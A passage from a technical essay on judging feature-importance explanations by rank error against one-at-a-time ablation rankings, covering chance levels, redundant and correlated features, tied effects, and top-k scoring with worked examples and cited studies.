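An error of 40 places is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy for a feature in the middle of the ranking than for one at the top. A random order puts a middle feature within 40 places of its true rank 41% of the time, but the top feature only 21% of the time. If researchers compare raw errors across a whole ranking, the middle features will tend to look accurate even when the explanation contains no information about them.

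Schwab and Karlen's experiment used only features near the top of the ablation ranking, so its rank errors should be compared with the chance level for those features. If they are the top five of 196 blocks, their average chance level is 95.5, not 65.3. The five invented rank errors in the previous section's table (2, 1, 7, 2 and 26) average 7.6, about 8% of that. Even the block with an error of 26 is much closer to its true rank than it would usually be in a random order.

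For someone reading the explanation, though, an error of 40 places matters more at the top of the ranking than in the middle. At the top, it removes the most important feature from any short list, whereas the reader may not notice that the 98th block has become the 138th. Kumar and Vassilvitskii raise this problem for search engines in *Generalized Distances between Rankings*. They object that the footrule and tau penalize misplacing a relevant document no more than misplacing an irrelevant one, and ignore whether the mistake is near the top or bottom of the list. Their generalized versions weight both items and positions, and still satisfy a form of the Diaconis–Graham bounds.

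One could do the same for explanations by weighting each feature's rank error by its share of the total absolute ablation effect. The chance level would be the average of the individual features' chance levels, with the same weights. But the result would depend on the sizes of the effects, so it would no longer compare only the orders. If one or two effects were much larger than the rest, the result would be little more than the rank error of those features.

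### What averaging hides

Suppose one explanation of 196 blocks swaps every pair of neighbors, so that each block is one place out. Another only swaps the most important block with the block 98 places below it. Both explanations have a footrule of 196 and a mean rank error of 1. The first is harmless for almost any purpose, but the second no longer ranks the main reason for the prediction near the top. Rho and tau don't help much, since they are still 0.985 and 0.98 for the second explanation. Its two large errors are obvious in the list of individual rank errors but hard to see in the mean, rho or tau.

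Averaging over images loses information in the same way. A mean rank error of 10 over 100 images could come from 100 explanations that are each off by about 10 places, or from 90 good ones with a mean error of 4 and 10 with a mean error of 64, which is practically chance level. The average doesn't help a user who receives one of those 10, so the spread across images is worth reporting too.

The problem is worse when inputs differ in size. The chance level is 6.7 for a review of 20 words and 66.7 for one of 200 words, so long reviews dominate an average of raw errors. Normalizing each explanation's error before averaging avoids this.

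Per-feature errors are necessary when the question is about individual features, as in Schwab and Karlen's test of their error bars. A developer who suspects that a method keeps underrating one column of a loan table also has to look at that column's error across many applications. It is better to keep the sign of the rank difference here, because a column that is always ranked ten places too low has the same mean rank error as one that is ten places too low half the time and ten places too high the other half, but only the first is consistently underrated.

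A single coefficient is better for comparing two methods or testing whether an explanation beats chance, partly because the errors within one explanation aren't independent. In B C D E A, all five features have a rank error above zero, but correcting A's score alone would put every feature in the right place. Someone who read the errors feature by feature might wrongly conclude that the method had misjudged B, C, D and E as well.

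## Does removing one feature at a time give the true importance?

The measures in the previous section all treat the ablation ranking as correct. It is correct only about how the explained model's output changes when one feature is missing and all the others are present. People often mean something else by importance, and an explanation can be right in that other sense and still have a large rank error.

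For an image of 196 blocks, each effect compares the intact image with one that has 195 blocks, so it doesn't reflect how the model behaves with half the image missing. One of Schwab and Karlen's referees likened CXPlain's version to the partial F-statistic in linear regression, which measures how much a variable adds to a model that already contains all the others.

### The case for calling it ground truth

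Ablation measures a feature's effect on the model directly, without fitting an approximation to the model. Schwab and Karlen add that observational data usually can't confirm the two assumptions behind Granger's definition of causality: that the data include every relevant variable, and that the cause comes before the effect. Both assumptions hold for a trained model on deterministic hardware, because its output depends only on its inputs and comes after them.

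The measurement is also exact and takes a manageable amount of computation. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, note that for a prompt of n tokens (the word pieces a language model reads), n runs give the exact result of deleting each token on its own. They look for a method that takes less computation only because prompts can be very long. An exact Shapley value for an image of 196 blocks would in general need the output for all of the roughly 10<sup>59</sup> subsets of the blocks, so in practice people estimate it from a sample. Sampling error in the reference would make rank error less reliable, because small errors are enough to reorder features with similar scores.

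The effect of removing a feature is its true importance only if the replacement value takes away the feature's information without adding any of its own, which is often doubtful. Importance must also be defined as the change from removing that feature alone, and careful measurement can't justify that choice of definition.

### Two features that do the same job

Suppose a model has two inputs, A and B, which are both on, and ablation switches one of them off. If the output is 1 when at least one input is on, switching off A changes nothing because B is still on, and the same goes for B. Both ablation effects are 0, although the two inputs together determine the output. If the output is 1 only when both inputs are on, switching off either one reduces it to 0, so each has an ablation effect of 1.

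A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds across every order in which the features could appear. With "or", the first input to appear adds 1 and the second adds nothing. With "and", the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so its Shapley value is 1/2 in both models.

| | A or B | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Output with both on | 1 | 1 |
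| Output with one on | 1 | 0 |
| Output with neither on | 0 | 0 |
| Ablation effect of each input | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each input | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In each model, the two Shapley values add up to 1, the change in output from removing both inputs. The effects of removing each input alone add up to 0 in one model and 2 in the other.

The "or" example comes from Štrumbelj and Kononenko's *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (2010). They call one-at-a-time removal "myopic", although Kononenko had helped develop it. Their method gives each input 1/8, because they treat a hidden input as equally likely to be on or off. With both inputs hidden, the expected output is then 3/4, which leaves 1/4 to divide between the two inputs.

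Adding a third feature can turn the disagreement into a large rank error. Suppose a model scores a hotel review by its log-odds of being positive, starting from 0. It adds 3 if the review contains "superb" or "wonderful" (or both), another 0.2 for "superb", and 1 for "quiet". A review with all three words scores 4.2.

| Word | Ablation effect | Rank | Shapley value | Rank | Rank error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
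| superb | 0.2 | 1 | 1.7 | 0 | 1 |
| wonderful | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| quiet | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

An explanation that gives the exact Shapley values has a mean rank error of 1.33, the worst possible for three features. A random order would average 0.89, yet the explanation contains no mistake. Of the three words, removing "quiet" would change the score most, while "superb" and "wonderful" together account for most of the score.

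Gradients can differ from ablation effects even when features don't interact. If a model computes 2a + b, with a = 1 and b = 5, the gradient is larger for a (2 against 1), but setting a to zero lowers the output by only 2, while setting b to zero lowers it by 5. The gradient still correctly shows which input the output is more sensitive to.

Sarpong and Commey argue that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties one prefers. That seems right as long as "importance" is undefined. But the question of what would happen if one word were missing has a definite answer, which is the ablation effect.

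### Does one-at-a-time removal assume that effects add up?

Another of Schwab and Karlen's referees objected that masking features one at a time assumes their contributions are additive, which the referee thought very unlikely for deep networks. The referee accepted that masking them separately saves computation, but called it an "extreme approximation" that Schwab and Karlen needed to point out.

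The measurement is valid for any model, so the objection, taken literally, goes too far. The assumption is needed only when someone treats the effects as a full account of the prediction. Ablation checks a feature's contribution in only one case, with all the other features present. This doesn't matter in an additive model, where the contribution is the same whichever other features are present, but it can matter a great deal in any other model. CXPlain's training target divides each feature's increase in error by the sum of the increases, as if they were parts of a whole. For the "or" model that sum is zero, so the shares are undefined.

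Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, show how little of a Shapley value comes from the single-removal effect. With n features, the ablation effect $a_i$ enters the Shapley value $\phi_i$ with a weight of 1/n:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\,a_i + \text{(what } i \text{ adds to smaller sets of features)}$$

For 196 blocks, that is about half a percent. Their proof shows only that the second term isn't zero, so their conclusion that the two quantities can't be equal except in a degenerate case is too strong. In an additive model, the second term is $(n-1)a_i/n$ and the sum is $a_i$. The referee therefore had the right condition, since additivity guarantees that one-at-a-time removal and the Shapley value agree.

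A developer can check for interactions between features by removing them in pairs. *iLOCO* (2025) adds the effects of removing each feature alone, then subtracts the effect of removing both. It uses models retrained without the features, but the same calculation works for a fixed model. A negative result points to features that can replace each other, as in the "or" model (0 + 0 − 1 = −1), and a positive one to features that contribute more together than separately, as in the "and" model (1 + 1 − 1 = 1). But an image of 196 blocks has 19,110 pairs, and testing pairs can't detect three blocks that all do the same job.

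### How much redundancy is there in practice?

Text often repeats information, so the "or" case arises in practice. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers built from language models, which choose an answer to a question about a document without writing any text first. They removed one sentence or table row at a time from the training documents and recorded how far the probability of the chosen answer fell. Then they trained a small linear model to predict those falls from the classifier's attention weights, which govern how much each part of the text contributes to the computation. The design is close to CXPlain's, with single-removal effects as the only training target.

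The linear model, which had learned to predict the measured effects, was tested on 3,279 questions for which people had marked the relevant evidence. On 20 of 24 classifiers, the model's top-ranked feature was marked evidence more often than the feature with the largest measured effect. The two methods did about equally well on questions where a single passage could change the answer. The linear model did better on other questions, including those where the document gave the evidence twice.

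This is evidence that single removal misses duplicated evidence, but the comparison isn't clean. The linear model also did better on questions that the classifier could answer without the document, where an ablation effect near zero accurately describes the classifier. Cheng and colleagues were looking for passages relevant to the question, whether or not the classifier relied on them. Still, wherever the linear model moved a duplicated passage up the list, it moved away from the ablation ranking, so the improvement would increase its rank error.

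Partial overlap also distorts the effects. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the credit for a task among language-model agents. In one case, agents A, B and C have reference credits of 3, 11 and 0, but removing one agent at a time gives them 0, 8 and 0. These figures fit a task on which B alone would score 14 and A alone 6. Single removal gives A the same score as C, which contributed nothing. When every agent has a duplicate, each removal gives 14 − 14 = 0, so the agents can't be ranked.

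For some purposes, a duplicate feature should score zero. *MinShap* (2026) describes a chain in which one variable influences a second, the second a third, and the third the outcome. Anyone who knows the third variable gains nothing from the first two, yet all three get positive Shapley values. A hospital deciding which blood test to stop ordering would want a redundant test to score zero. But the effect of removing each feature alone isn't a safe guide to removing several at once. If two tests duplicate each other, dropping either one loses nothing, but dropping both can lose the information they share.

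### Correlated features

Correlation in the data is a different matter from redundancy in the model. Suppose a loan table lists an applicant's income both per month and per year. One model might use only the yearly column, another only the monthly one, and a third might add half the weight of each. Their predictions would be practically identical. Ablating the yearly column would have the full effect in the first model, none in the second and half in the third, and each result would be correct for its own model. (A model retrained without the yearly column would simply switch to the monthly one, which makes retraining a test of the data more than of the original model.)

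In *Challenges in Variable Importance Ranking Under Correlation*, Liang, Jemielita and colleagues (2024) simulated data in which two correlated features mattered exactly as much as three uncorrelated ones. As the correlation rose, shuffling one feature at a time in a random forest ranked the correlated pair too high. Another method, which swaps each feature for an artificial copy designed to preserve the correlations, ranked the pair too low once the correlation reached 0.5. Both methods alter one feature at a time, so one-at-a-time removal doesn't by itself determine how correlated features should rank.

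Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a more general limit on whether a ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever the model's importance scores do. A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, with no ties. The theorem assumes that for any two features j and k in a correlated group, training can produce one model that scores j higher and another that scores k higher.

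The proof is by contradiction. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, say j, and a stable ranking keeps j first for every model. But a faithful ranking has to put k first for the model that scores k higher. The proof checker Lean has verified the result.

The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that two such models exist. Caraker and colleagues argue that they must exist if the features are interchangeable and training has no built-in preference between them, because each order then comes up half the time. The exceptions they list are uncorrelated features, a training procedure that always yields the same model, and an algorithm that favors particular features. They call one step of the argument informal (that two scores almost never tie exactly), but the main theorem doesn't depend on it. Real features are seldom fully interchangeable. One of their examples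 is income and debt-to-income ratio, and a lender's data could easily favor one of these consistently. Even so, they found instability in 68% of 77 public datasets.

The theorem doesn't rule out a correct ranking for one model. Without the stability requirement, a ranking can be both faithful and complete, as the ablation ranking for one image and one classifier is whenever no two effects tie. Rank error never compares retrained models, so the theorem doesn't invalidate its reference ranking. But the theorem does limit how far a result carries over to other models. A lender who finds a low rank error for this year's credit model can't assume that the same explanations will suit next year's retrained version, even if the two models approve the same people.

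Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the scores over 25 or more retrained models and reporting features as tied when their order keeps changing. This is a sensible way to describe what such models generally learn from the data. But an applicant rejected by one particular model needs the reasons that applied in that model, and the averaged ranking could well have a larger rank error for that model than a ranking computed from it alone.

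### Which output, and with which sign?

*Explaining by Removing* (2020), a framework for explanation methods that remove features, separates methods that measure the effect on the prediction from methods that measure the effect on the loss, which is the model's error against the true label. Ablation effects in log-odds are the first kind, and CXPlain's training target is the second. The two kinds rank features differently when the model is wrong, and with only two classes the rankings are exact opposites. Suppose the digit classifier gives an image of a 3 a 0.95 probability of being an 8 because of a stray mark at the upper left. Removing the mark lowers the log-odds of an 8, so the mark ranks first by its effect on the prediction. Removing it also reduces the error, so it ranks last by loss.

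Such images are rare for a classifier this accurate, but they are the ones a developer most wants to understand. To apply rank error to them, the developer has to state which class's log-odds the ablation ranking uses.

Signs cause trouble on correct predictions too. Here are invented effects for a review that reads "superb food, awful service", which the model rates as positive:

| Word | Ablation effect | Rank by signed effect | Rank by absolute effect |
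|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| food | 0.3 | 1 | 2 |
| service | −0.1 | 2 | 3 |
| awful | −1.8 | 3 | 1 |

"Awful" ranks last by signed effect, because the model would be more confident without it, but second by absolute effect. An explanation that gives the exact size of every effect but omits the signs has a mean rank error of 1 against the signed ranking, only slightly better than the 1.25 expected by chance. In a 200-word review, "awful" alone could have a rank error of 198.

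Schwab and Karlen's rank error experiment left out features like "awful", and their comparison of methods used absolute scores. Combining the two by ranking absolute SHAP scores against signed effects would penalize SHAP for taking absolute values, which SHAP doesn't require. The scores and effects should at least be both signed or both absolute. Signed effects show which features supported the prediction, and absolute effects show which features the output depends on.

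### When the test repeats the training target

CXPlain learns from growth in error, and rank error judges it by changes in log-odds. The two put the four blocks of the 8 in the same order, as they must for any single image. With the usual cross-entropy error, −log(p), both depend only on $p_{\setminus i}$, the probability of the label's class with feature $i$ ablated, because $p$, the probability for the intact image, is the same for every feature. Eliminating $p_{\setminus i}$ gives the direct link:

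$$\Delta\varepsilon_i = \log p + \log\!\left(1 + e^{\,\text{effect}_i - \text{log-odds}(p)}\right)$$

The right-hand side always grows with the effect, so the two orders match. Dividing by the total to get shares also keeps the order, as long as the total is positive.

The match depends on using the same masking and the label's own class for both quantities. It also fails for other kinds of error, such as squared error. Suppose a model predicts a house price of 12 when the true price is 10. If ablating one feature lowers the prediction to 9, the output changes by 3, but the squared error falls from 4 to 1. If ablating another feature raises the prediction to 13, the output changes by only 1, but the squared error grows from 4 to 9.

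For the digit classifier, the ablation ranking is what CXPlain was trained to predict, computed for new images. A low rank error on those images would show that CXPlain had generalized and could reproduce, from the pixels alone, an order that otherwise takes 197 runs of the classifier to compute. That would be an achievement comparable to high accuracy on unseen test data, but it wouldn't show that the order reflects the features' true importance. For the hotel review, a perfectly trained CXPlain would rank "wonderful" last and still have a rank error of 0 for every word.

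The same overlap makes rank error a poor way to choose between methods with different aims. The referee's suspicion that Schwab and Karlen's main comparison favored CXPlain would carry more weight against rank error, which tests the same feature order that CXPlain is trained to reproduce. Anyone who compares methods by rank error should also compare them against a ranking by estimated Shapley values and check whether the same method does best.

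Masking features together, as that comparison did, at least allows for redundancy. In the hotel review, masking the top word by ablation effect ("quiet") lowers the score by 1, while masking the top word by Shapley value ("superb") lowers it by only 0.2. The result reverses when the top two words are masked. Masking the top two by ablation effect ("quiet" and "superb") lowers the score by 1.2, while masking the top two by Shapley value ("superb" and "wonderful") lowers it by 3.2.

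## What happens when many features have the same effect?

In the hotel review, every word had a different ablation effect, so the ranking was clear. Many real inputs contain dozens of features with exactly the same effect, usually zero. Ablation gives no reason to rank any of these above the others, but computing rank error requires a rank for each one. How the code assigns those ranks can affect the result more than the quality of the explanation does.

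### Where ties come from

Most of an MNIST image is black background, and setting those pixels to 0 has no effect, so they all tie. Ablating a unit that is already off in a neural network also has no effect. Redundant features can tie too, because when two features do the same job, removing either one alone can have no effect.

Models built from decision trees often use only some of a table's columns. Neuhof and Benjamini (2024), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, trained one on Nomao, a public dataset with 118 columns, and 31 of them had an average SHAP importance of zero. If no tree uses a column, changing its value can't change the output, so its ablation effect is zero too.

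Explanations also produce ties of their own. A ten-feature LIME explanation of a 196-block image, for example, has 186 scores of zero.

### One explanation, several results

Suppose 120 of the 196 blocks in a digit image are blank and have no effect, while the other 76 each have a different positive effect. An explanation that ranks those 76 in the correct order, above all the blank ones, seems as good as a ranking can be.

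The blank blocks share ranks 76 to 195. If the code breaks the ties at random, a blank block's two ranks are independent draws from those 120 places. The chance-level formula gives an average difference of about 40 places between them. The 76 useful blocks have no error, so the mean error over the whole image is 120 × 40 / 196, or about 24.5. This is more than a third of the 65.3 average for a random explanation.

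Code rarely breaks ties at random. Many sorting routines are stable, so they leave tied items in the order they had in the array. For an image, this order usually runs from the top-left corner to the bottom-right, so a blank block at the top edge gets a better rank than one at the bottom. If the explanation gives all the blank blocks a score of exactly 0 and the same code sorts both lists, the tied blocks end up in the same order in both, and the mean rank error is 0. But if the code sorts one list from high to low, and sorts the other from low to high and then reverses it, the tied blocks end up in opposite orders. Their average error is 60 places, and the mean over the whole image is 36.7.

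The same scores can therefore have a mean rank error of 0, 24.5 or 36.7, depending on how the code orders tied features, which papers rarely describe. Urbano raises a similar problem with rank-biased overlap, a measure of how similar two rankings are. Researchers usually average it over every possible order of the tied items, which doesn't show how much the result could vary. Also reporting the best and worst cases, here 0 and 36.7, would show how much of the error comes from the ties.

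### Average ranks

Statisticians usually handle ties by giving tied items the average of the ranks they share. The blank blocks then all get rank 135.5 in the ablation ranking. If the explanation gives them tiny but different scores, it still spreads them over ranks 76 to 195, which are on average 30 places from 135.5. The mean rank error falls only to 18.4, and no explanation that gives every block a different score can have a lower error.

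An explanation that gives the blank blocks exactly 0 has no error, because their average rank in the explanation is also 135.5. Average ranks therefore favor methods that produce exact zeros over methods that produce scores like 0.0001, although a user would treat the two the same way. Rounding tiny scores to zero before ranking removes the difference, but it requires choosing a threshold.

### Counting pairs

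Kendall's tau can handle ties by leaving tied pairs out of the count. In the version called tau-b,

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - I}{\sqrt{N_a N_e}}$$

where C is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order and I the number they put in opposite orders. $N_a$ is the number of pairs with different ablation effects, and $N_e$ is the number with different importance scores. The image has 19,110 pairs, of which 7,140 consist of two blank blocks. The explanation with tiny different scores gets the other 11,970 right, so its tau-b is 11,970/√(11,970 × 19,110), or 0.79. It falls short of 1 only because the explanation separates blocks that ablation doesn't.

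Dividing by $N_a$ alone gives Somers' D, which is 1 for this explanation. That seems fairer, since ablation provides no evidence about the order of the blank blocks. But neither coefficient gives an error for each feature.

Computer scientists have also developed distances for partial rankings, which are rankings with ties. *Computing Distances Between Partial Rankings* (Bansal and Fernández-Baca, 2008) describes two that add to the count of wrongly ordered pairs. One adds a penalty between 0 and 1 for each pair tied in only one ranking. A penalty of 1/2 is what such a pair would add on average if a coin toss broke the tie. The other, called the Hausdorff distance, counts the pairs tied only in the first ranking and those tied only in the second, and adds the larger count.

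Ronald Fagin and colleagues proved in *Comparing and aggregating rankings with ties* that several such metrics are within constant multiples of each other, so two rankings that are very close by one metric are close by all of them. The metrics can still differ on which of two mediocre explanations is closer to the ablation ranking, as an example below shows.

### Dropping the features without an effect

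Schwab and Karlen avoided most of the problem by scoring only pixels with an ablation effect above 0. They also kept only the top 2.5%, so the first rule probably made a difference only in images with very few useful pixels. If the first rule were applied to the whole image of 196 blocks, it would leave 76 blocks with no ties, and the perfect explanation would have a mean rank error of 0.

The drawback is that a useless feature never gets an error of its own, however high the explanation ranks it. Suppose an explanation puts 30 blank blocks first and the 76 useful ones after them in the right order. If the code drops the blank blocks and ranks the rest again, the explanation also scores a perfect 0, although its top 30 blocks are all background. If the code keeps the original ranks, each useful block is 30 places out, so the error reflects part of the mistake. Schwab and Karlen define ranks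 from 0 to p − 1, which suggests that they kept the original ranks, but they don't say when they applied the filter.

A better way to keep rank error as a per-feature measure would be to use what Neuhof and Benjamini call a rank-set, which contains every rank a feature could have if the ties were broken differently. The rank-set of a blank block is 76 to 195, and that of a useful block is a single rank. The error could then be the distance from the explanation's rank to the nearest rank in the set. A blank block in 150th place would have no error, while one in first place would have an error of 76.

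The table applies these remedies to four invented explanations. The explanations in the first and last rows give the blank blocks different scores. When an explanation contains ties, the last three columns use average ranks or, for tau-b, leave out the tied pairs. The column for dropped blocks uses new ranks for the remaining 76 blocks.

| Explanation | Random tie-breaking | Average ranks | Tau-b | Blank blocks dropped | Distance to rank-set |
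|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 useful blocks in order, then the blank ones | 24.5 | 18.4 | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |
| 76 useful blocks in order, exact zeros for the blank ones | 24.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10 in order, exact zeros for the other 186 | 58.8 | 40.4 | 0.40 | 14.3 | 20.2 |
| 30 blank blocks first, then the 76 useful ones in order | 47.4 | 41.6 | 0.49 | 0 | 21.0 |

In the last two rows, which explanation scores better depends on the remedy. Tau-b gives a better score to the explanation that starts with 30 blank blocks than to the short list that correctly names the ten most important blocks. Average ranks give the short list a slightly better score. Of the two partial-ranking distances, the one with a penalty of 1/2 puts the short list closer to the ablation ranking (5,032.5 against 5,850), but the Hausdorff distance puts it further away (10,065 against 9,420). Most users would prefer the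 short list, so these measures are a poor guide when an explanation was never meant to rank every feature.

### SHAP on the internal features of GPT-2

Ties had a large effect on the results in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026), which studied GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The numbers inside such a model are hard to interpret one by one, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite them as a combination of learned features, only a few of which are on for any given text. The autoencoder in this study had 32,768 features and took its input from the model's seventh layer.

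Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two small classifiers, called probes, to tell positive from negative movie reviews using the features' values at the last token. The linear probe got 76.1% of validation sentences right, and the small neural network got 73.5%. They then used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to a probe's output.

To measure the ablation effects, however, they edited GPT-2's activations. They set a feature to zero, converted the result back into activations, and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word changed. They compared this with a run through the autoencoder without any edit, so that the autoencoder's inaccuracy didn't count as an effect. They deliberately tested the SHAP scores against GPT-2, but this makes a low correlation harder to interpret. The scores may misrepresent the probe, or the probe may use the features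 differently from GPT-2.

In a global test, Xie and Al-Moubayed steered 116 features, meaning they increased them instead of ablating them. All 116 had a weight in the linear probe and were on in at least 5% of validation sentences. Steering can have an effect even when a feature is off, so it largely avoids ties at zero. The Spearman correlation between the size of a feature's average SHAP score and the size of its effect was 0.256 for the linear probe and 0.279 for the neural network, both statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With signs included, the correlations were −0.054 and −0.157, and neither was significant.

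SHAP and two gradient methods agreed much more closely with each other, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 on the neural network. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods isn't evidence of faithfulness, which seems right, since methods with similar formulas can share errors. Their positive results are also fragile. When they repeated the test on ten random samples of 20 features, no association remained statistically significant after correction across the whole set of tests.

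Xie and Al-Moubayed ran the local test on 100 sentences. For each sentence, they took the 20 features with the largest SHAP scores for that sentence (local scores) and the 20 with the largest average scores over 2,000 sentences (global scores). This gave 40 candidates, or fewer when the two groups overlapped. They ablated each candidate and correlated the sizes of the effects with both the local and global scores, first for all candidates and then only for those that were on in the sentence.

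| Probe | Candidates | Local scores | Global scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | All | 0.414 | −0.269 |
| Linear | Active only | 0.202 | 0.285 |
| Neural network | All | 0.345 | −0.223 |
| Neural network | Active only | 0.077 | 0.371 |

With all candidates included, local scores beat global ones on all 100 sentences. With only active features included, the difference wasn't significant for the linear probe, and global scores did better for the neural network.

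The ties explain much of this. On average, only about 23 of the 116 filtered features are on in a sentence, so many of the globally important candidates are off and ablating them has no effect. Strictly, this is true only of features that are off throughout the sentence, because the ablation covers every token and the scores cover only the last one. The way the candidates were chosen then widens the gap between the two correlations. In an extreme case, the two lists of 20 don't overlap, all the local candidates are on and all the global ones are off. Local scores would then have a correlation of 0.80 with the effects, and global scores −0.80, even if neither set contained any information about the order of the active features.

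Xie and Al-Moubayed also checked whether the gap was wider in sentences with fewer active candidates. The share of active candidates explained only 2% of the variation in the gap for the linear probe and 8% for the neural network. Ties could still have a large effect, because a bias that is similar in every sentence creates little variation between sentences. They also kept all the candidates but controlled for how strongly each feature was on. Local scores still correlated with the effects (0.184 and 0.150), so they contain some information beyond activity.

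Local scores also remained clearly better than global scores at matching the direction of the effects. For the linear probe, the signed correlation with the effects among active features was 0.144 for local scores and −0.311 for global scores.

The results for all candidates reflect a real advantage of local scores. A ranking that puts an inactive feature near the top is wrong about that sentence, and local scores avoid this error. But SHAP isn't needed to see which features are active. A fair test would report separately how well the scores distinguish features that have an effect from those that don't, and how well they order the features that have one.

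### When effects are nearly equal

A feature with a tiny effect may still be relevant. Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences by adding or deleting a sentiment word, and checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to the features that the edit had changed than to randomly chosen ones. SHAP did so about 79% of the time for added words, but only 52% for deleted words, close to the 50% expected by chance. They suggest that deleting a word changes many features slightly, but none enough to be detected. They warn against treating a null ablation result as proof that no feature carries the effect.

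Small effects also make the ranking unstable. If two features have effects of 0.0031 and 0.0030, their order is exact when the replacement value is fixed, but it doesn't matter in practice, and a slight change in the procedure could reverse it. Giving tied features their average rank doesn't help, because these effects aren't equal. Many explanation methods also add random error.

For a model that predicts bicycle rentals, Neuhof and Benjamini averaged SHAP scores over samples of 50 observations and repeated this 1,000 times. In 69.4% of the samples, the working-day feature ranked just above the month feature. In 29.1%, these two swapped places and the other features stayed in the same order. Each sample gives a complete ranking but doesn't show this uncertainty.

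Their remedy is a confidence set for each rank. They test every pair of features for a difference in average importance, correcting for the number of tests, and then count how many features are clearly more important or clearly less important than each one. Suppose that, of seven features, two are clearly more important than the month and three are clearly less important. The month's rank must then be 3 or 4. The sets are designed to contain all the true ranks at once with a chosen probability. In simulations with a 90% target, they did so almost 100% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. Exact ties widen the sets further, so each of the 31 unused Nomao columns could have any of the bottom 31 ranks.

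A simpler option is to treat effects as tied when they differ by less than some threshold. But with a threshold of 0.05, an effect of 0.04 is tied with both 0 and 0.08, which aren't tied with each other. *Comparing and Aggregating Partial Orders with Kendall Tau Distances* distinguishes items that are equal from items that can't be compared, and near-ties often can't be compared. Sorting features with near-tied effects into groups of equals would either merge features that clearly differ or separate some that don't. Rank-sets avoid this if they count only the features whose effects differ by more than the threshold.

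### Guarantees of a stable order

More computation can settle some near-ties. *Provably Stable Rankings with SHAP and LIME* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) starts with SHAP scores estimated from random samples and tests whether the top score is clearly above the second, then the second above the third, and so on until a test fails. If the first K tests succeed, the top K features are in the right order with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The paper's algorithms can also keep sampling until a requested number of ranks pass.

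The number of samples needed to separate two features' scores grows with the inverse square of the gap between them. If the sampled contributions of two features each have a standard deviation of 1, separating scores that are 0.1 apart takes about 770 samples per feature at the 95% level. A gap of 0.01 takes about 77,000, and more sampling can't settle an exact tie. Goldwasser and Hooker recommend setting a maximum number of samples and accepting a shorter list or a weaker guarantee if that isn't enough. In *MCIR*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) prove ranking bounds for their own importance measure only by assuming a margin between the scores, so those bounds don't cover near-ties.

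Reporting tiers of features is often more sensible than reporting an exact order. Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, calculate how far each SHAP value could change if a decision tree had received a few more training examples with unknown labels. For one patient whom a tree classified as non-diabetic, allowing for two extra examples gave score sizes of 0.133 to 0.141 for blood glucose, 0.122 to 0.135 for body mass index, and 0.053 to 0.073 for age, which came third. The order of the first two is therefore uncertain, but both are clearly above everything else, which is probably all a doctor needs to know.

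Zhu and colleagues point out that overlapping intervals can exaggerate the uncertainty, because the lowest value for one feature and the highest for another may require different extra examples. Calculating the range of the difference between the two scores avoids this problem.

None of these methods checks a ranking against ablation. Goldwasser and Hooker guarantee the order that SHAP would give with unlimited samples, but that order can still differ from the ablation ranking, as it did for the hotel review. A stable ranking doesn't have to match ablation either, since ranking pixels by their position in the image would be perfectly stable regardless of how removing them affected the model's output.

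Confidence sets can still make rank error more informative. Suppose a block's confidence set in the explanation is ranks 40 to 60, while its rank-set in the ablation ranking is 76 to 195. Neither ties nor sampling noise can easily explain the 16-place error between them. Very wide confidence sets would hide such gaps, so a method shouldn't get credit for a small gap that comes from using too few samples.

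## What changes when only the top features are scored?

Scoring only the k highest-ranked features, as Schwab and Karlen did with their top 2.5%, excludes most of the ties. It also fits how people use explanations. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 of them called the set of top features "the most critical piece of information" they rely on. They usually looked at the top 5 to 10. Eighteen also paid close attention to the order of those features, and 19 to their signs.

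The other reason for a cutoff is that the order of lower-ranked features is often mostly noise. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran several explanation methods 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets. Across runs, the scores of low-ranked features overlapped more than those of high-ranked ones.

A measure that covers every feature can also miss changes among the top ones. In *Robust Ranking Explanations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023) made two slightly altered versions of an input and compared each version's explanation with the original one. The explanation with the closer scores overall (a distance of 0.07, against 0.10) shared only 36% of the original's top 50 features, while the other shared 92%.

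A cutoff is therefore reasonable, but "the top k" can mean several things, and the choice can decide which explanation looks best.

### A winner that depends on k

Ten features are numbered from 0 to 9 by true rank, so feature 0 has the largest ablation effect. Explanation X ranks features 0 and 1 correctly and reverses the order of the other eight. Explanation Y swaps features 0 and 5 and ranks the rest correctly.

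Over the true top 2 features, the rank errors sum to 0 for X and 5 for Y, so X does better. Adding feature 2, which is truly third, reverses the result because X ranks it last, seven places too low. The sums are then 7 for X and 5 for Y. Over all ten features, they are 32 for X and 10 for Y, and a random order would average 33.

X is better for a user who reads only two reasons, but Y is better for one who reads five, because it gets four of the true top five. Reporting only k = 2 or only k = 3 would hide this reversal, so it's worth reporting several values of k.

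### Whose top features?

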